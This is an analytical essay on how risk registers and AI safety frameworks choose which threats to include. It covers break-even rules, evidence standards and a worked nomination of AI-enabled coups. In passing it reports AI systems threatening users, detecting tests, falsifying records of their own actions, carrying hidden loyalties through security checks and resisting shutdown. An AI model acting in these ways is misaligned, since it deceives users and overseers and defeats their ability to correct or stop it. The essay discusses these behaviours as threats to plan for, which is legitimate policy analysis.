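A risk register is useful because it is short. If Britain's had 2,000 risks instead of 87, ministers would still have to choose which ones to prioritise. People can invent disasters much faster than officials can assess them, so officials have to leave most of them out to keep the register workable.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls talk of extinction a distraction. It claims that speculative risks dominate debate while observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power, are neglected. Existing lists only partly fit this description. AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes and leave out jobs and discrimination, but the British government's analysis of chronic risks covers jobs and bias and omits loss of control.

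*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power, one of the two main arguments for expecting AI to threaten humanity's survival. Governments have held an international summit on that threat, and California's legislature has passed a bill aimed largely at it. The paper argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. That standard is reasonable for a law that restricts an industry, but a much weaker argument could justify having a few officials write a planning scenario.

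Very large harms also cause a problem for ranking threats by probability multiplied by damage. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Also counting ten million billion future people who might otherwise have lived raises the total to ten million expected deaths, which outranks almost every real emergency. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because anyone can demand any amount of effort by describing a big enough disaster.

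*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the Pascal's mugging objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This reply depends on numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. But a sceptic who raises the objection must assume that the probability of AI catastrophe is tiny, and that assumption also needs support.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* also points out that the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

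### When a low estimate is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed why a calculation that a threat is extremely unlikely can mislead. Some people would exclude a threat because of such a calculation. But if experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, that figure is correct only if their argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give:

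P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first half of the sum covers the case where the experts are right, and the second covers the case where they are wrong.

Suppose experts argue that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Their argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 1 in a million, or 0.99 in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 1 in a thousand, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the chance that the experts made a mistake.

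An argument could plausibly have a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, even though lives depended on them. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory or in the calculations. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%.

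It is much harder to estimate how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed. The table keeps the other two figures fixed and varies this one.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | About 101 in a million |
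| 1 in 10 | About 1,001 in a million |

The total varies a thousandfold depending on a number that is a guess, so the formula can show that a very low estimate is unsafe to rely on, but it can't supply a reliable replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their models, but conclude that the result will always be a guess because no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong.

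*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once estimated the chance of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, causing a black-hole disaster to be below 10^-40. Suppose there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument behind that figure was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was. The total probability would be about 10^-18, which is 10^22 times the original figure but still negligible for most purposes. A huge correction therefore doesn't by itself justify putting a threat on a list.

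Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error should raise an estimate close to zero, even if an error could just as easily mean the true chance is lower, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning lowers near-certain predictions. Suppose someone has an argument that AI catastrophe is 99.9% certain, but admits a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. That person should put the total risk at about 90%.

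Estimates in between usually change much less, so the formula has little effect on the tournament's 3% median. It applies mainly to people who are confident that an AI takeover is practically impossible.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the example above, the total would fall to about 1.1 in a million. Independent arguments may be hard to find for AI. Two reassuring arguments about a model might both assume that it behaves the same way in tests as in use, and both would fail if it did not.

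### A break-even rule

Officials may not need a precise probability to decide whether to include a threat. They need to know whether the probability is high enough for inclusion to be worth its cost:

Include the threat if its yearly probability > yearly cost of including it ÷ loss that inclusion would avert

Suppose an entry on a national register costs £2 million a year in staff, research and exercises, and preparation would cut the cost of a £50 billion disaster by 5%, or £2.5 billion. The entry is worth funding if the probability of the disaster is above 0.08% a year, or one in 1,250. An official who puts the probability at 0.2% and a colleague who puts it at 5% disagree by a factor of 25, but both should support the entry. The threshold is also far below the 0.5% a year in the insurers' 1-in-200 standard.

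The rule can also account for limited money and attention. If officials could use the same £2 million to avert £10 million of harm from another danger, they should count that £10 million as the cost, which raises the threshold to 0.4%. Scarcity is therefore a reason to raise the threshold, but not to exclude every threat that lacks a precise estimate.

Officials can't prepare for a disaster that nobody can describe, so an entry for one might avert almost no harm. In that case, no probability would be high enough to justify including it. This is a good reason to require each entry to describe a causal pathway to harm, even when nobody can estimate its likelihood.

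The rule doesn't solve Pascal's mugging, because an unlimited loss would lower the threshold to zero. Officials could limit the problem by counting only losses they can publicly justify including, such as deaths and damage within the period the list covers.

Officials who follow the rule will also look wasteful most of the time, as they did after swine flu.

### Studying a threat and restricting a technology

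The same rule shows why a government needs less evidence to study a threat than to restrict a technology. The figures below are illustrative, and the disaster costs £50 billion in every row.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the loss averted | Yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | £2 million | 5% | 0.08% |
| Less useful research and planning | £2 million | 0.5% | 0.8% |
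| Restriction | £2 billion | 5% | 80% |
| More effective restriction | £2 billion | 50% | 8% |

Even a restriction that averts half the loss is justified only if the threat is 100 times as probable as it must be to justify the first research programme. The restriction's cost includes the products people never get to use, and a government can't fully recover that cost by lifting the restriction later.

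Research can also improve the next decision, whether it shows the danger is worse than people thought or gives officials a reason to drop it. Hiscott (2025) argues in *Smokescreen* that a warning based on the best available theories should be enough to justify a thorough investigation. Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is weak here, because government research into a threat hardly limits anyone's freedom.

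This difference matters for AI companies because including a threat in a safety framework can commit them to much more than studying it. A tracked category at OpenAI can require the company to halt development, so it has a better reason than the British government to demand strong evidence before adding one. That doesn't justify demanding the same evidence before it funds research on a threat or reports related incidents. A company that uses one admission test for all these decisions holds research and reporting to the standard meant for halting development.

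Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a compromise in which governments and companies agree on restrictions in advance but apply them only when a model shows a dangerous capability. A company might then have to prove that a determined attacker could not get advice on weapons from the model. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive could still agree on what should happen if it does. But the compromise needs a test for each capability, so it would not help with autonomous replication or other threats that developers say they can't yet measure.

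### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in September 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That month, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that the evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard, and worried that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

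*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure, such as openly prejudiced statements, than about a model's subtler prejudiced associations. And a system can look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful flights. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore keep missing the same kinds of danger.

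Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify delaying substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

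Some measures don't require a government to decide beforehand which risks are real. One proposal lists 15 of them, including registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, documenting how to shut them down, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A duty to report incidents, for example, could reveal a threat that no one had listed.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 17 signatories had ties to AI companies that the 2024 statement did not disclose, and that one was a vice president at Meta. They compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. It was fair to criticise the missing disclosures, but they don't show that the statement's argument was wrong. Hiscott, who largely agrees with Casper and colleagues, concedes that the tobacco comparison has limits because some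 leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own technology.

Casper and colleagues also addressed the objection that the paperwork in their proposal is a burden. They replied that it is far less burdensome than a ban, and that leading developers had already promised to do much of it. This reply is more convincing for registration than for outside risk assessments, which could take skilled people weeks.

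The other objection was that disclosures could lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. The reply was that this would happen only if the information persuaded people to act. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but it won't reassure companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already uses the company's disclosures against it. Casper and colleagues expected companies to have this incentive to keep quiet, so they want disclosure to be compulsory.

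By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and 19 colleagues published a new paper in *Science*. He discussed it in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), where he said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not stop governments from acting, and acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to obstruct regulation. The group wanted much the same measures as Casper and colleagues had: more transparency from companies, outside testing before release and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

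Two other reports reached similar conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responded to gaps in the evidence by examining public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, asks policymakers to set up reporting by the leading developers. The two camps still differ over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

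### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the report, Bengio and colleagues discuss the evidence dilemma, which is the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. They attribute it to gaps in scientific understanding, information that companies do not share, commercial pressure to move fast and institutions that respond slowly.

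Waiting might help fill the scientific gaps, but it won't make a company publish what it knows. Some evidence is also becoming harder to get, so a government that waits could end up with worse evidence about more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. They also expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at the same rate, which would make independent replication too expensive for most researchers.

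On loss of control, they report that some experts find it implausible while others think it could end in human extinction. They still conclude that managing it could require substantial advance preparation. Casper and his co-authors could cite this to support acting before the evidence is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that preparation need not mean restriction, and that the numbers can't justify restriction because expert opinion varies so widely.

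Acting early can also go wrong. Several governments chose which models to regulate by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which these thresholds do not count. Casper and colleagues had defended the thresholds for process rules, arguing that a badly drawn one would mostly cause unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss a dangerous model, leaving the government without the reports it was counting on.

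## Ways to find and correct wrongful exclusions

A government that wants to prepare early has to find out which threats its criteria have wrongly excluded. Sam Hilton, an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew on twelve interviews with current and former civil servants in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in February 2021. He concluded that Britain's classified assessment neglected improbable risks, risks likely to emerge only after its two-year window, and risks whose likelihood nobody could estimate well.

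Officials at the time left out any risk they thought less likely than about once in 100,000 years. Hilton objected that this rule works only if officials can estimate likelihood reasonably well. For a highly uncertain risk they have to guess, and a low guess excludes the risk just as a reliable estimate would. The government has since partly corrected this by assessing accidents and natural hazards over a longer period and publishing a likelihood scale with no minimum.

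Twelve interviews are a small sample, and Hilton had helped campaign for the committee he was addressing. But his account fits what happened with coronaviruses. The officials he spoke to thought their 2017 estimate for new diseases had been justifiable at the time, although published research already warned that a pandemic other than influenza could kill millions. Officials who think their estimates are reasonable are unlikely to look for mistakes in them, so someone else needs a way to point them out.

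### Candidates from outside

Outsiders can nominate threats or check the whole list. According to Hilton, Switzerland sends its assessment to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research centre, for a second opinion, and Norway consults people in every sector. Britain consults experts too, but the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that the government had little contact with business. Among the committee's witnesses, only the trade association UKHospitality had discussed risk with central government.

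Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessment, told the committee that "we cannot just open the floodgates" to everyone with a passing interest. His worry was reasonable, since open nominations would attract cranks and industries looking for subsidies. A one-page form could screen out many of them if nominators had to explain what would cause the harm, how it would unfold and why no existing entry covers it.

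Nominating a risk also achieves little unless officials have to respond. When an MP asked in February 2026 about adding loss of control to the register, Jarvis replied that the government keeps all its risks under review. He neither agreed to add it nor refused with reasons that the MP could dispute.

Broad inventories can also suggest risks that may have been wrongly excluded. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published frameworks, had passed 1,700 entries by its *Repository Update* (2025). MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A company that copies a single framework, even a good one, will therefore leave out risks that others include.

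An entry in the repository shows only that somebody has described a risk, not that the risk is plausible or severe. Authors also borrow from one another, so ten mentions may come from one original idea. The repository is more useful for comparison with governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts more than 1,000 of them by the risks they cover, among other things. Someone looking for wrongful exclusions could start with risks that researchers often describe and governments rarely address. Chin covers only six catastrophic risks, but his account is more useful to an assessor because he sets out the steps leading to each harm and compares it with a historical case.

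### Estimates, scenarios and failures

Once a threat has been nominated, officials may want a number even though they have no past cases to count. In structured elicitation, experts answer privately, compare their reasons and then answer again, and an analyst combines the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this approach to break an AI threat into parts that experts can estimate separately. For cyber attacks, the calculation is roughly:

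Yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the damage rises to $80 million. Someone who considered only the change in the success rate would have expected $40 million, half the true figure.

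Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, would change each part of the calculation. Experts give a best guess and a range, and a computer draws thousands of values from those ranges to show how uncertain the total is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian statistics to update the experts' estimates when new evidence arrives, instead of starting again. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cybercrime and compares human estimates with those of language models.

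The method helps two experts with different totals see which part they disagree about. It is harder to know whether a total is right. Experts are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, but nobody can check this for AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are too scarce to test most such models. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market.

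Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for a record of how well their past probability estimates matched events. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. Assessors could build a partial record by publishing forecasts of near-term events, such as how many AI agents will escape a test in the next year, and scoring them afterwards. Hilton points out that the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, already publishes reviews of its own errors.

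Officials can also write a scenario without estimating its likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, explains that people usually do this to encourage exploration. A detailed scenario may have almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so its low probability is a poor guide to the wider danger. The oil company Shell uses such scenarios to test its long-term plans. In "grim storytelling", another technique in the review, participants face a crisis in which every option is bad and discuss what they could have done earlier.

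There is some evidence that scenarios help people learn roles and make decisions, but it doesn't show that they help officials find the right threats. The Academy warns that readers may assume the scenarios they are given are the only possible ones. A planning team given three scenarios about AI-assisted hackers could be less prepared for an accident than a team given none.

Another approach is to work backwards from a failure. Engineers do this with a fault tree, which branches from an unwanted result into the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose a hospital cannot switch off its AI agents. The agents might be resisting shutdown, nobody might know which computers they run on, or staff might be afraid to stop them because patients' drug doses depend on them. The last two causes don't require a rogue AI, so officials who began by asking how likely a rogue AI is might never have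 found them.

Researchers working for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission tested every single-point failure in the electricity and digital communications networks, regardless of cause, and traced the effects into water, rail and roads. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor, told the House of Lords committee about similar work in which 40% of the electricity failures tested spread to other infrastructure. Such a study finds weak points without estimating how likely a failure is, but it needs an accurate map of how assets are connected. The commission's researchers lacked data on many connections and often assumed that assets near each other were linked. A map of which hospitals and banks rely on which AI models would have worse gaps, because researchers couldn't infer those links from location.

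### Reopening a decision

A published record of rejected threats would let outsiders challenge the reasons. In the case of volcanic ash, officials had dropped the risk to aviation from natural hazards, and MPs never found out why. A decade later John Beddington, the former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that before the eruption "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". Both accounts could be true if the dropped entry never mentioned volcanoes, but without a record nobody can tell whether officials rejected the danger or overlooked it.

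Publishing risk assessments helps people find mistakes in them. Hilton says that much of his work on Covid-19 was possible only because the government had published its estimates for disease. But a list of attacks that a government has not prepared for could help an attacker. Officials could publish the general type of each excluded threat and the test it failed, and keep the details secret. Companies have another reason to hesitate to publish, because a record that they considered a danger and dismissed it could be used against them in court.

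A watch list keeps a rejected threat in view and states in advance what would change the decision. OpenAI's research categories keep threats in view but don't specify what would change the decision. The Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan comes closer. Hilton praises it for being designed to adapt to different rates of sea level rise, so planners don't have to settle on one forecast now. But sea level is unusually easy to monitor, because it rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and observing it doesn't change it. Signs of an AI threat may appear only inside a company, or only after the harm has begun.

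Reviews of incidents and near misses can supply those signs, but they help only if someone has to act on them. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient. Karen Reddin, who took part, told the House of Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to implement the lessons while the government was occupied with Brexit. In the same year, Exercise Alice simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. The 2019 assessment still put deaths from a new infectious disease at 200. Officials had rehearsed a threat similar to Covid-19 but had not changed the entry that would have made departments plan for it.

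Reviews also tend to prepare people for a repeat of the last disaster. Hilton notes that spending rises after an emergency and then falls, while other risks get no more attention than before.

If exclusions had an expiry date, a decision to leave out a threat would lapse on a set day unless someone renewed it and gave reasons. This would force a review even when nothing had happened. The nearest British proposals concern risks already on the list. The Lords committee wanted officials to reassess these every year, and fast-changing ones more often, while the Royal Academy of Engineering would set each interval by how sensitive the risk is to changes in technology and society. The case for a deadline is stronger for excluded threats because, unlike listed risks, they have no owner who may notice a change. Gideon Henderson, then a government scientific adviser, told the committee that regular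 deadlines force action but cannot replace continual checking. Busy officials may also renew an exclusion by copying last year's reasons, which is less likely if someone new has to sign the renewal.

### Preparing without naming the cause

All these methods require somebody to think of the threat first. Britain's 2026 register has one entry that partly avoids this requirement. In its pandemic scenario, which includes the unidentified "Disease X", officials describe the consequences without specifying the cause. They assume that up to half the population falls ill.

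The unknown disease in the UK's 2025 risk register looks a lot like the scenario in the 2011 influenza plan. The UK Government gives the register's figures as 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. In a population of about 69 million, that means roughly 2.4% of those who fall ill would die. The 2011 plan assumed the same share of people falling ill and a death rate of up to 2.5%. In an earlier edition of the register, the Cabinet Office explained that the scenario assumed a respiratory disease because pandemics since 1900 make that the most likely kind.

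The planning around the scenario has improved most. After Covid-19, officials began to consider all five routes by which a disease can spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The Cabinet Office reports that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. No new pandemic has tested the approach yet, but a planner who has considered all five routes is less likely to build a system that works only against influenza.

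The other way to prepare is to plan for consequences that many emergencies share. The House of Lords committee urged the government to organise its whole assessment around them. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the committee that different disasters often have very similar knock-on effects, so it might make sense to start with those effects. British officials already combine them into planning assumptions, which set out how large each effect might be and how long it might last. But general plans miss what is specific to one cause, as Britain found with contact tracing in 2020. The committee therefore also asked for a second, smaller list of risks that are exceptionally severe or need specialised planning.

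An unknown AI failure belongs on that second list. Narayan, the junior minister in the science department, wrote in March 2026 that AI models could pose new risks "by behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", and planners cannot name such behaviour in advance. The right-hand column below shows what an entry might contain.

| Part of the entry | Disease X | Unknown AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A pathogen nobody has identified | A fault, misuse or unexpected behaviour in a widely used AI system |
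| How it spreads | Five routes of transmission | Shared models, agents moving between networks, stolen copies, people acting on bad output, machines under AI control |
| Assumed scale | Half the population falls ill | A model that a third of hospitals, banks and councils rely on becomes unsafe to use |
| Duration | Several years of pressure on health and social care | Two weeks without the model, then months of checking its past work |
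| Capabilities needed | Stockpiles, expert teams, vaccination | Records of who uses which model, rehearsed ways to disconnect it, staff who can work without it |
| Likelihood | 5–25% over five years | None given |

The entry leaves the likelihood blank because officials have no series of past AI disasters from which to estimate it. The entry's weakest part is its assumed scale, a third of hospitals, which is a guess. The scenario also resembles an ordinary IT outage, just as Disease X resembles influenza. Officials should therefore write a second version in which switching off the model does not end the emergency.

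That version would need different capabilities because AI agents, unlike a virus, might read the emergency plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also falsified some records of their own actions. Investigators would need records that the agents could not alter and a way to communicate outside the affected systems.

### One threat from nomination to decision

None of the four leading AI developers lists the threat of a small group using AI to seize power. Suppose someone nominated it for Britain's register in December 2026 and supported the nomination with *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the AI research organisation Forethought.

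The first step is to check the causal pathway. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Forethought describes how AI could remove that obstacle. In one scenario, a government facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty into later models, which pass security tests and reach the armed forces. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons or hack military systems.

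These pathways are specific enough to pass, and the threat is severe enough, although assessors would have to score the loss of constitutional government without a death toll. They might disagree about whether it needs its own entry. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI systems with so much power that misaligned ones could easily take it for themselves. If so, the threat overlaps with loss of control, and some safeguards would help against both.

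Reasonable assessors would disagree most about likelihood. The invented figures below show how two people who accept the same pathway can estimate very different likelihoods.

| Question, over five years | Worried assessor | Sceptical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be capable enough, and widely enough used in the right institutions? | 50% | 20% |
| If so, will someone try? | 5% | 1% |
| If someone tries, will it work? | 20% | 5% |
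| Chance of a successful seizure | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The sceptic can say that coups have been rare in stable democracies, and that Forethought's argument depends on AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. The worried assessor can answer that models have since improved enormously, especially at hacking, and that coups are rare partly because soldiers can refuse. More evidence about AI capabilities would reduce their disagreement about what AI can do, but it would do little to settle what powerful people would do with an opportunity none of them has had. The official method would add another dispute, because it assesses malicious acts over only the next two years, and a shorter window would lower both estimates.

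The two assessors could still use the break-even rule to find a measure they both support. Suppose they put the loss at £500 billion. A full entry costs £2 million a year and would avert 5% of the loss, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the threat occurring is above 0.008%. A place on a watch list costs £50,000 and would avert 1%, so it is worthwhile above 0.001%. The worried assessor supports both. The sceptic, who thinks the threat is 50 times less likely, rejects the full entry but supports the watch list.

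A watch list needs signs, and each is worth checking against the present before it is adopted. For example, a developer keeping its most capable model to itself is a weak sign of exclusive access, because Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had such a model and no plans to release it, and a company can have good safety reasons for that. A better sign would be that a developer uses such a model for months while no outsider can see what it is used for. Other signs could be that auditors find a hidden loyalty in a model already in use, or that armed forces adopt AI weapons that one person can direct without anyone else's consent. Any of these last three would trigger a new decision on whether to give the threat a full entry.

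The threat also needs an owner. Lead departments answer to ministers, who might themselves carry it out. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. A parliamentary committee with its own technical staff would be more independent, but it could not order a department to prepare. Assessors could reasonably disagree about which weakness is worse.

The published decision might then read, "This threat was placed on the watch list in December 2026. Assessors disagreed mainly about whether anyone would attempt it. It will be reviewed by 30 June 2027, or sooner if a warning sign appears." Six months is short for a national register, but AI changes too quickly for a longer interval to be safe. If nobody renewed the decision by that date, the threat would go back to the assessors rather than drop off the list.

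### Keeping the lists short

Officials who adopted all these methods could soon have too many threats to manage. The British register is already growing, from 89 risks in 2025 to 95 in 2026, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by BCI, a professional body for business continuity. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that even the 38 risks in the 2020 edition gave little guidance on where to spend money. David Blagden, an academic, suggested that lists grow because nobody wants to be proved wrong.

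The committee called the classified assessment too long to be useful, but its own requests would make it longer. It asked for several scenarios for some risks, 15-year assessments for others and new scenarios for disasters that spread from one system to another. It hoped that a searchable website would make the longer assessment manageable. A website would make the assessment easier to read, but it would not give departments more staff to plan for the risks in it.

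The best approach is to spend far more time on some threats than on others. If an official spent half a day on each of the MIT repository's 1,700 entries, the work would take almost four years. Grouping them first by shared consequences might leave 100 clusters, which would take less than a year at two days each. Officials would record a rejection for most clusters, add some to the watch list, and need a department to write and rehearse a plan for only a few. Expiry dates should apply to listed risks too, so that officials have to justify keeping an entry as well as leaving one out. They already remove some entries, as they did with Russian gas supplies in 2026.

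Officials could still fill a watch list with threats they would rather not decide about. A fixed limit, such as 30 threats, would make them choose. The limit would sometimes exclude a threat that matters more than one on the list, but officials would record the reason, and the decision would expire on a set date.
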